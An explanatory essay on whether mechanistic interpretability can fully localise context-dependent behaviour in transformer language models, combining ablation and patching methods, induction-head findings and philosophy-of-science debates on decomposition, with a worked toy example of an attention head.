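# Whether mechanistic interpretability can fully localise context-dependent behaviour in neural networks

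## What full localisation would mean in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying which internal parts produce it and what each part does. A behaviour here means a specified pattern in a model's outputs over a specified range of inputs, measured by a number. To localise a behaviour is to assign it, or a step in it, to particular parts of the network. This is difficult in language models because what a part does, or whether it matters at all, can change when the rest of the text changes, which is called context dependence. Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation can be when that happens.

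Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave language models with three to four billion parameters a list of up to a dozen labelled sentences. For example, a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labelled "bar", and a gorgeous evening with old friends is labelled "foo". An unlabelled sentence follows, about a place the writer would not go back to, and the model continues with "bar". The labels have these meanings only within the prompt, so if they are swapped in the examples, the right answer for the same final sentence becomes "foo".

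The pairing of "bar" with bad meals exists only in the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt. The weights don't contain it, because training fixed them before anyone wrote the prompt. Localising the ability therefore requires identifying the mechanism that builds and uses such pairings, and the explanation has to hold for other labels and sentences too.

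### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, or multilayer perceptron. These components read the vector at a token's position, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is

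$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. A final matrix converts $h_L$ at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The final matrix acts on the sum of the components' outputs, so each component makes its own direct contribution to every logit, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. A normalisation step rescales the sum, but on any given input the scale is a single number, so the contributions still add up. When Gao and Gao added the contributions of all heads and MLPs on a prompt, they recovered the model's answer logit to within 0.05.

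The sum holds for only one prompt at a time, so it does not achieve localisation. Each term depends on what earlier components have written, and a different text produces different terms. Measuring how much a head wrote on one prompt is therefore not enough to predict what it will write on the next.

Attention heads are where most of this dependence enters, since they are the only components that move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to $i$ a key vector $k_j$. The match between query and key sets the share of attention $a_{ij}$ that position $j$ receives:

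$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and the value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$ determine what it copies. The attention shares add up to one, so an extra sentence earlier in the prompt can reduce the share each of the other sentences gets.

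In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because one part of the head determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and a separate part determines how those tokens affect the output, so the head cannot favour only the correct combinations.

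MLPs work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. In a standard transformer, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters.

This design doesn't limit a component to one function. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, features (directions in the activations that stand for something) overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as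 a hypothesis because neurons can also respond to several unrelated things when there are enough dimensions.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, do at least two different tasks. One head in the model's eleventh layer helps to copy digits and to predict the strings of encoded characters at the end of some web addresses. On synthetic prompts for each task, removing that head hurt performance more than removing any other head in the layer.

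### Removing parts and swapping their outputs

Such experiments usually measure damage by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, in nats. Suppose the model gives the right answer, "bar", a probability of 0.70 and the wrong answer, "foo", 0.10. The margin is $\ln(0.70/0.10) = \ln 7$, or about 1.95 nats. If a researcher removes one head and the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.25, the margin falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, a drop of about 1.25 nats on this prompt.

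A real result also needs many prompts and a control. Gao and Gao removed twenty heads together and lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on average, which cuts the odds of the right label over the wrong one by slightly more than half. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by 0.02 nats. Yet removing any single head of this type lowered the margin by no more than 0.09 nats, so a search that tested heads one by one could easily have missed them.

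The difference between the right and wrong answers' logits is a more consistent measure of a component's effect than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, while the logit difference changes by the same amount either way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also favour the logit difference because it detects components that push against the right answer. However, it also rises when an intervention only makes the wrong answer less likely.

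Ablating, or "removing", a component means replacing its output with a reference value, and the choice of value affects what the ablation tests. Zero is the simplest choice, but a component may never output anything near zero in normal use, so later layers receive input unlike anything from training. Other options are the component's mean output over a set of inputs, or its output on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both of these delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave in place whatever is constant. For example, if every prompt in the set is a list of labelled sentences, a mean ablation preserves a head's contribution to recognising that format, so a head that does nothing else will look irrelevant.

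Activation patching makes the comparison explicit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with its saved output. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the text mentions. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify components that carry information about the language.

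The direction of the swap also matters. If a step works only when parts A and B both have the right input, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the experiment identifies both. Restoring only A in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong. If either part can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one repairs it, while corrupting only one has no effect because the other takes over. Showing that a part is necessary is therefore different from showing that it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that patching supports either finding only for the prompts in the experiment.

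### The induction head

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a behaviour. The simplest well-understood one uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the name Dursley, which the tokeniser splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has occurred once and the text has just reached "Mr D" again, the model should predict "urs".

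1. At the first occurrence, a head in an early layer attends from "urs" to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream at "urs" the information that "D" came before.
2. At the second "D", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any position whose key carries "D came before". Its attention lands on "urs".
3. The value and output weights of this later head, the induction head, copy the identity of "urs" forward and raise its logit.

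*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "urs" and the second "D" share no information until the early head supplies it. Elhage and colleagues tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. When there is no earlier match, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

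An induction head copies "urs" in one text and something else in the next. Its output depends completely on context, but one rule covers every case: find the last place the current token occurred and copy what followed. Output that varies with context therefore doesn't by itself prevent localisation. Localisation becomes difficult if the rule itself changes, or if the head also follows other rules.

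In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their exact copying on random sequences, then observed the same heads taking part in looser, more abstract pattern matching. They proposed that these heads produce most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large models.

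*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from the prompt. Performance dropped to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and stayed somewhat above chance in a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Copying therefore consists of two behaviours with separate mechanisms, which a test on random tokens could not have revealed.

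### Three strengths of claim

"We have localised this behaviour" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A one-prompt account identifies which parts of a model, connected in which way, produced its answer to a single input. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for such accounts of multiple-choice exam questions and found that, on average, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on a question. A one-prompt account is the weakest kind of claim, but it can be harder to establish than a broader one. On a simple grammatical task in GPT-2 small, circuits limited to 1,000 connections recovered less than half of the model's performance when built for single prompts, while one circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the connection scores, which is reduced by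 averaging over many prompts.

A task account covers one task over a range of prompts. Researchers specify the task with a dataset, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. They usually average this performance, which can hide individual prompts where the circuit fails. The result also depends on which prompts the dataset includes. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words found different sets of heads, with a common core that carried over between relations, so a circuit found on one relation would be partly right for another.

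An every-context account, the most demanding kind, names the parts, gives each a fixed role, and holds whatever else the text contains. Full localisation of a behaviour requires such an account across the behaviour's whole stated range, with nothing important left out. Formal tests of completeness try to make that last condition precise. Researchers in the field aim for something close to full localisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

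It is doubtful that attention heads have fixed roles. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) repeatedly fitted adjustable gates to the heads to find which ones help or hinder a task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. The paper concludes that heads may lack modular, context-independent roles and instead work in overlapping groups. Alternatively, several heads may do the same job, with each run selecting different ones. In that case, the roles could be fixed and only the need for any one head would vary.

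Few people doubt that one-prompt accounts are possible in principle. Once the prompt is fixed, every attention weight is a fixed number, and anyone with enough time can follow the arithmetic. The dispute is mainly about task accounts and every-context accounts. People disagree about how wide the range of contexts can be before the parts or their roles change, and about whether a change of role invalidates the explanation or only complicates it. The second question is an older one in the philosophy of science.

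### Locating and explaining

Correctly locating a computation can still leave it unexplained. If ablating a head lowers the margin, the head matters, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show what function the head serves. The twenty heads whose ablation caused the 0.74-nat drop might recognise complaints, find labels or copy them. Gao and Gao needed further experiments to argue that the heads match the new sentence against the examples and copy the matching label. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Ablation can help with the first and last steps, but researchers still have to work out what each part does.

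Conversely, every step of a model's arithmetic can be known without yielding a usable explanation. Elhage and colleagues rewrote one-layer attention-only transformers as tables giving the effect of each token on every other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries. The researchers concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in these models, but that they understood them as one might understand a giant linear regression, because the tables contained far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

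## What decomposition and localisation require

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a system can be explained through its parts when those parts change roles. Most of their examples are cells and brains, but the premises of their arguments apply to any system with many interacting parts. The disagreement is easier to follow after looking at a system that decomposes cleanly.

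### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, described one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Thick walls divide a building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ at a rate of $K_{ij}$ times the difference in their temperatures:

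$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 1 & 0 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j K_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

The first two rows represent the cubicles in one room, and the last two represent those in the other. The temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per hour, so it halves about every 21 minutes. The difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.04 per hour, so it takes about 17 hours to halve.

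Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each block behaves almost as if the others were absent. Over a long period, the blocks affect each other only through an aggregate, which here is a room's average temperature. Someone studying one room for half an hour can therefore ignore the other room, and someone studying the building for a week can ignore the cubicles. If the flow between rooms rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the two half-lives become 14 and 21 minutes, and it no longer makes sense to study the rooms separately over any period.

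A transformer's components add their outputs together, but that alone does not make it nearly decomposable. Near-decomposability depends on how strongly the parts influence each other, and later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. In the building, the entries of $K$ are constants, whereas attention shares, which set how strongly one position in a text influences another, depend on the text. A transformer's matrix therefore changes with the prompt, and it may have clear blocks for some prompts and none for others.

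### Two research strategies that can fail

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned Simon's idea into an account of how scientists work. Decomposition, in their sense, means treating a system's activity as the result of several simpler operations and identifying those operations. Localisation means assigning them to particular parts. Scientists can do either without the other. A psychologist can divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval without knowing where in the brain they occur, and a surgeon can find that damage to a particular region abolishes speech without knowing what the region computes.

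Bechtel and Richardson regard decomposition and localisation as research strategies. A scientist who adopts them assumes that the system is at least nearly decomposable, and that assumption may be wrong. In one of their cases, Eduard Buchner found in 1897 that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he named zymase. Biochemists later found that fermentation is a chain of reactions, most of which have their own enzyme. Buchner had assigned the whole activity to one part, and a finer decomposition corrected the error. Other failures cannot be corrected this way, because the parts interact so strongly that they do not have separate functions.

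In language models, Gao and Gao removed twenty attention heads together, which at first localised a behaviour without decomposing it into steps. The induction circuit is both localised and decomposed, since researchers can name each step and the head responsible for it.

### The holist argument

Decomposition and localisation have worked well in parts of neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the Harvard neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases he could follow signals from one group of neurons to the next and see how a sequence of simpler computations made up a complex one. He then moved to the cortex, where complex behaviours have been hard to explain this way, and he now thinks neuroscientists may need a different idea of what understanding is.

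Holists hold that some systems resist decomposition and localisation in principle. Silberstein and Chemero's *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2012) defines mechanistic explanation by localisation and decomposition, then argues that systems neuroscience contains good explanations that violate both, "on any non-trivial construal of these concepts". Defenders of mechanism can stretch the term to cover explanations that use neither, or they can admit that there are counterexamples.

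Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localisation.
2. Decomposition and localisation require parts whose functions stay the same across contexts.
3. In complex systems, the functions of parts change with context.
4. Complex systems therefore have no mechanistic explanation.

Holists often leave the second premise unstated, but Chemero and Silberstein came close to stating it when they wrote in a 2008 paper that reductionism needs "context-independent or invariant fundamental parts with intrinsic properties". By complexity they mean interactions between components, some of them over long distances, that depend on timing and context. They argue that where these interactions occur, the parts do not locally determine what the whole can do. The phenomena they want to explain include cognitive capacities, as well as disorders such as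 schizophrenia and autism, which they link to the brain's connectivity.

They prefer an explanation based on the shape of the network and how its activity changes over time. Charles Rathkopf made a similar case in 2018 with measures from graph theory. One is characteristic path length, the average number of steps between any two points in a network. Another is the clustering coefficient, which is high when the neighbours of a point tend to be neighbours of each other. A network with short paths and high clustering is a "small world", and a disease spreads through it quickly. The pattern of contacts explains the speed, and describing each person in turn would add little.

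None of these writers denies that brains have parts or that some behaviours of some systems are decomposable. Rathkopf proposes mechanistic explanations for simple interactions and network explanations for complex ones. So a holist can accept everything known about induction heads and still doubt that mechanistic explanation will extend to, say, what determines a model's tone.

### Where the argument is open to attack

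Some mechanists have been tempted to drop the first premise, that mechanistic explanation requires decomposition. This makes their position easy to defend but nearly empty, because any causal account of a system would then count as mechanistic.

The third premise needs checking case by case, because the output of a part such as an induction head can change with context while its function stays the same. The heads in GPT-2 small that do two or more unrelated tasks are better evidence for the premise, although a broader description might cover all of a head's tasks.

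In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston disputes the second premise. He argues that it describes only one kind of decomposition, atomism, which combines two conditions. The first, intrinsicality, requires researchers to specify what a part does with limited reference to the system around it. They can still mention background conditions. For example, a muscle fibre moves a hand only if there is a hand and a signal arrives. An atomist can accept this, because a missing hand stops the fibre from doing its job without giving it a different job. The second, priority, requires explanations to run from parts to whole, so researchers must isolate the parts and describe what each does before combining them.

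Together the conditions imply that each part has one consistent function. A part's internal make-up alone might enable it to do two things, but determining when it does each would require looking at the rest of the system, which priority rules out. The conditions also limit how far a system can reorganise itself, since any new behaviour has to combine functions from the same fixed list. Atomism is attractive because a short list of functions would explain a great deal.

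Holists cite three properties against decomposition, and Burnston defines each in terms of what a part's function depends on:

- **Context sensitivity**: the function can change with events outside the part.
- **Interactive dynamics**: the function depends on interactions between parts or quantities in which timing matters.
- **Network dependence**: the function depends on how the system is wired together.

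A transformer's attention heads respond to the rest of the text, and an induction head can find its match only because an earlier head supplies information about preceding tokens. Within a single pass, signals travel only forward through the layers, so a transformer comes closest to interactive dynamics when it processes text it has just generated.

Burnston concedes that all three properties refute atomism. If what a part does changes with its surroundings, a description of the part alone cannot specify its function. He denies that the properties also refute decomposition.

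### Contextualist decomposition

His alternative, contextualism, has weaker requirements. Researchers must be able to say what function a part performs within a given context. Different parts must also have different functional profiles, meaning that their functions vary across contexts in different ways. The division of labour in one context need not carry over to the next.

Burnston's main example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as processing motion. Experiments on monkeys showed that 94% of its cells also respond to depth. These responses predict an animal's judgements of depth, and electrically stimulating the area changes those judgements. MT can also represent depth when nothing is moving.

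An atomist could look for a broader function that covers both motion and depth, but "processes visual information" fits many other areas equally well. MT also cannot be divided into a motion region and a depth region, because the same cells do both. Division is more promising in neural networks, where researchers can split a neuron's or a head's activity into features that need not correspond to separate parts of the network. Burnston's objection applies to spatial subdivision, so a head that performs two tasks might still turn out to contain two features with one function each.

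If one brain area has several functions, something has to select the right one. Burnston suggests that multiplexing does this, with background electrical activity changing what a group of cells contributes. The summed activity of a patch of roughly 10,000 neurons rises and falls rhythmically. Suppose a group of cells fires equally often for a light stimulus and a dark one, so the number of spikes doesn't show which one is present. If the "dark" spikes come at the peak of the rhythm and the "light" spikes at the trough, another region that follows the same rhythm can distinguish the stimuli by when the spikes occur.

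In a 2012 experiment by Canolty and colleagues, monkeys either reached for a target or controlled a computer cursor through an electrode in the motor cortex. The researchers placed the electrode over cells that were active during reaching, so the same cells took part in both tasks. Individual cells fired in one relation to the background beta rhythm (about 12 to 30 cycles per second) during reaching and in another during cursor control. Across the population, the two patterns differed greatly, and each came back when the monkey returned to that task.

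Burnston thinks researchers can decompose this activity even though it is dynamic and context-dependent. On his account, the cells help to move the arm in one context and the cursor in the other. The example is weaker than he suggests because the experimenters connected the cursor to those cells, so the experimental setup gave the cells their role in moving it. "Moves the cursor" also names a task without specifying which operation the cells perform. The more useful finding is that a measurable signal distinguishes the two contexts.

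His answer to Rathkopf rests on a memory experiment. People drove a virtual friend from shop to shop in a simulated town, then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. The medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, synchronised with parietal and prefrontal areas at 1 to 4 cycles per second when people answered questions about space and at 7 to 10 when they answered questions about time. It was also the most central region in the network for both kinds of question, on measures that include the ones Rathkopf uses. The researchers went beyond describing the network's shape and took the region's centrality as a sign that it has a specific function, coordinating a slow rhythm across the brain while cortical areas reactivate the details of a memory.

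So network measures can guide decomposition, at least in these scientists' practice. It is less certain that they proposed the right function, since Burnston acknowledges that most of the studies he cites are correlational. But he points to two interventions on related rhythms. Disrupting the synchrony between hippocampus and prefrontal cortex impaired memory formation in rats, and forcing frontal and parietal areas out of synchrony interfered with people's choices between options of different value.

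Burnston claims that complexity alone does not show that a system is not decomposable, so a holist needs a further argument about the particular system. This is easier to defend than the claim that every system is decomposable, which he does not make.

### When each context needs its own account

Contextualism can seem too easy to defend, because whenever a part does something unexpected, a defender can add another context to the list. If every prompt counts as its own context, contextualism is trivially true of a transformer, because the arithmetic for any one prompt is fixed. Even coarse contexts multiply quickly. If twenty yes-or-no properties of a text could each affect what the parts do, there would be $2^{20}$ combinations, slightly over a million, and nobody would learn much from a separate decomposition for each.

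Burnston considers the worry that contextualism leaves only a "hodgepodge of single cases". He answers partly that researchers can discover which changes of context alter a part's function and which don't. Area MT represents depth in both moving and still scenes, so for that function all speeds of motion count as one context. He also asks for organising principles that explain what determines the functions in each context and how. He offers multiplexing as one example and expects other systems to have different principles.

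Let $g_P(c)$ be the function that part $P$ performs in context $c$. Atomism requires $g_P(c)$ to be the same for every $c$. Contextualism without organising principles allows any table of values, however long. An organising principle is a rule that is much shorter than the table and gives the right value for contexts not used to find it. Researchers could test for such a rule in a language model by using one set of prompts to work out what switches a component's role, then predicting its role on new prompts before running any ablation.

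Such a rule can also reveal structure that averages hide. For example, a system might have four parts, A, B, C and D. In one context, A interacts strongly with B, and C with D, each with strength 1. In another, A pairs with C, and B with D, at the same strength. All other interactions have strength 0.01. Within each context, the system is as nearly decomposable as Simon's building. Averaged over the two contexts, A has an interaction of 0.505 with both B and C, and so does D, so the four parts form a ring with no natural way to divide them. A researcher who knew only the averages might side with the holists, even though knowing what switches the pairing would allow a complete account in two lines. This is a practical concern as well as a philosophical one, because researchers usually average a circuit's performance over a dataset.

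The rule itself needs an explanation. The philosophers Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love argue that if outside influences determine how a mechanism behaves, the explanation has to include them. Those influences may depend on earlier ones, so the mechanism keeps growing. Burnston accepts that some systems could be too tightly integrated to have a good stopping point, and he treats this as a question for experiment. He mentions two possible stopping points in the brain. Moments when the beta rhythm is weak may clear one arrangement and prepare the cells for the next task, and a set of highly connected regions may determine which network becomes active.

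The influences on a part's role are easier to trace in a transformer than in a brain. During a single pass, only the text and the weights can determine that role, and researchers can record every intermediate step, so the chain of influences has a definite beginning. The chain lengthens when the model reads its own output. But to explain why even one head switches roles, researchers may need to include the heads that feed it, then the MLPs that feed those, until the explanation covers most of the network. The holist would then be right in practice, even though the regress ends.

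Contextualism also changes what full localisation should require. Allowing a part to have several roles is more reasonable than requiring one role for all inputs, an atomist standard that any system with multifunctional parts fails. The account must then include the rule that determines which role a part has in each context, and that rule must hold across the behaviour's whole stated range.

### Neural networks as mechanisms

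Philosophers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook criticise much of explainable AI for a divide-and-conquer approach that fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They argue that safety requires this understanding, and they recommend the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences to uncover a network's functional organisation. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Marcin Rabiza also draws on decomposition and localisation, and adds recomposition, which means putting the parts back together to understand how they jointly produce the behaviour. Recomposition matters because a list of correctly described parts can still omit the interactions that holists care about.

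In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, a good decomposition is something researchers find in the network, and a poor one misdescribes the network. *Discovering Complexity* more cautiously treats decomposition as an assumption that may fail for a given system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) leaves open whether there is a single correct decomposition.

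How far real networks depart from atomism is disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks and that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he says that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. If so, MLP neurons would be much closer to atomism than the multitasking attention heads of GPT-2 small.

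The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), sorts what a neuron does into modes, and some neurons have several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. What such a neuron does depends on context, so a complete explanation of it must include what triggers each mode. This looks feasible when each neuron has only a few modes. The larger difficulty is that a behaviour involves many neurons, and explaining each one clearly doesn't guarantee a clear account of what they do together.

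### Is "circuit" the right unit?

Researchers who call a set of parts a circuit often imply sparsity, localisability and modularity. Sparsity means that only a small share of the network matters for the behaviour. Localisability means that particular steps happen in particular parts. Modularity, in Simon's sense, means that the parts in the set interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. A network can have any of these properties without the others, and context dependence affects each differently.

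Sparsity has the best evidence, but most of it applies to one token at a time. As inneratom-ai reports, Tigges and colleagues tested a Qwen model that activates only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. The experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons in total. Zeroing all but the 320 most active, or roughly 7.8%, raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. The neurons kept can change from one token to the next. If each token drew its 7.8% at random from a single pool, fifty tokens would together use about 98% of the pool. Real networks don't choose at random, so the sets used for different tokens overlap more than this, but the calculation shows that a system can be sparse in every context and still have no small set of parts that is enough for all contexts.

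Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Larger models are therefore sparser when sparsity is measured as a share, but the explanation of each token is longer because it has to cover more neurons.

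A sparse set may also fail to be modular. Removing twenty heads can badly damage a behaviour even if those heads exchange more information with the rest of the network than with one another. Ablation would identify them, and a diagram of them would look like a circuit, but in Simon's terms it would cut across strong interactions. We would then have no reason to expect the set to behave the same way when its surroundings change.

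CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in the LessWrong essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, objects that researchers have not settled what a circuit is. The author had thought of circuits as units of selection, groups of parts that training preserves or eliminates together, much as natural selection acts on organisms. Their boundaries seemed a detail to formalise later. The author now considers the boundaries the main problem, because the theory's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions seem inconsistent. The author thinks the field needs a clearer ontology of computation, meaning an account of what kinds of things a network's computation consists of.

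The essay's own proposal, admittedly incomplete, starts from the idea that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together". Researchers would look for parts that training selects as a group and call those groups circuits. Circuits would then be defined independently of the prompts in one experiment, which context-dependent behaviour seems to require. But gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust every weight a little at each step, so a group need never be kept or lost as a unit. The proposal would need an answer to this problem, which biology mostly avoids because an organism survives or dies as a whole. Even a well-defined group might not match any division of labour, because training could strengthen two heads together if many texts need both, although only one of them does anything on a particular prompt.

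## How context changes what the parts of a transformer do

A part of a transformer can behave differently in a new text for four reasons, which people often confuse. The simplest is *new data*, where the part performs the same operation on different input, as when an induction head copies "urs" in one text and another token in the next. In *rerouting*, the part performs the same operation, but attention moves information from a different place in the text. In a *role change*, the part performs a different operation. In *substitution*, other parts take over its work, whether or not the original part still does what it did before.

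A role change conflicts with the idea that each part has one fixed role, and only contextualism can accommodate such a change. New data and rerouting are compatible with fixed roles because a single rule can predict both. Substitution is compatible with them too, but a list of parts found in one context will then be incomplete in another.

### A head that copies colours

Consider an imaginary attention head that helps a model to continue "The cup is red, the hat is blue. The cup is". The head works at the last token, and only three earlier positions get noticeable attention: "red", "blue" and the first token of the text. Its query and key vectors have four entries, which stand for *cup*, *hat*, *colour word* and *latest colour word*. Earlier layers have already recorded which object each colour belongs to, so the keys are

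$$k_{\text{red}} = (1,0,1,0), \qquad k_{\text{blue}} = (0,1,1,1), \qquad k_{\text{first}} = (0,0,0,0).$$

After "The cup is", the query is $(6,0,2,0)$. Dividing each dot product by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a score of $(6+2)/2 = 4$ for "red", $2/2 = 1$ for "blue" and 0 for the first token. The softmax turns these scores into attention shares:

$$a_{\text{red}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4+e^1+e^0} = \frac{54.6}{58.3} \approx 0.936, \qquad a_{\text{blue}} \approx 0.047, \qquad a_{\text{first}} \approx 0.017.$$

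Suppose the head raises each colour word's logit by twice that word's attention share, and copies nothing from the first token. It then adds 1.87 to the logit for "red" and 0.09 to the logit for "blue", which raises the margin of red over blue by 1.78 nats.

Ending the text with "The hat is" instead is an example of rerouting. The query becomes $(0,6,2,0)$, the two scores swap, and the head lowers the margin by 1.78 nats. Replacing "red" with "green" in the original prompt would be new data, because the scores would stay the same and the head would add 1.87 to "green". The same rule covers all these prompts: the head finds the colour of the object just named and copies it.

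Adding the instruction "Repeat the last colour you read" at the start of the text turns the example into a role change. Suppose the instruction causes an earlier component to replace the object in the query with a search for the latest colour word, so that the query is $(0,0,2,6)$.

| Prompt | Query | Scores: red, blue, first | Attention shares | Effect on margin of red over blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
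| Ends "The cup is" | (6, 0, 2, 0) | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | +1.78 |
| Ends "The hat is" | (0, 6, 2, 0) | 1, 4, 0 | 0.047, 0.936, 0.017 | −1.78 |
| Instruction added, ends "The cup is" | (0, 0, 2, 6) | 1, 4, 0 | 0.047, 0.936, 0.017 | −1.78 |

With the instruction, the head copies "blue" even though the text has just named the cup, so the rule about objects gives the wrong answer. The last two rows have identical attention shares and outputs, so nobody could tell rerouting from a role change using those rows alone. A researcher would have to keep the instruction and switch between "cup" and "hat", which would show that the object no longer makes any difference.

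Whether an attention head's role changes with context depends partly on how specifically the role is described. The head's weights are fixed, so its role stays the same if it is described as copying from the position whose key best matches the query. But that description fits nearly every attention head, and it cannot be used to predict what a head will do without knowing what the earlier layers put into the query. The description should be specific enough to yield predictions that could turn out wrong.

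Substitution would occur if the text ended with "The clear daytime sky is". An MLP might supply "blue" from an association stored in its weights, with the head contributing little.

### Heads in ordinary text

Some attention heads hardly depend on context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads whose attention is predictable from the types of tokens present, including some that always attend to their own position. These heads do essentially the same computation on different data when the text changes. The attention of induction heads is much less predictable from token types, because it depends on an earlier pattern in the particular text.

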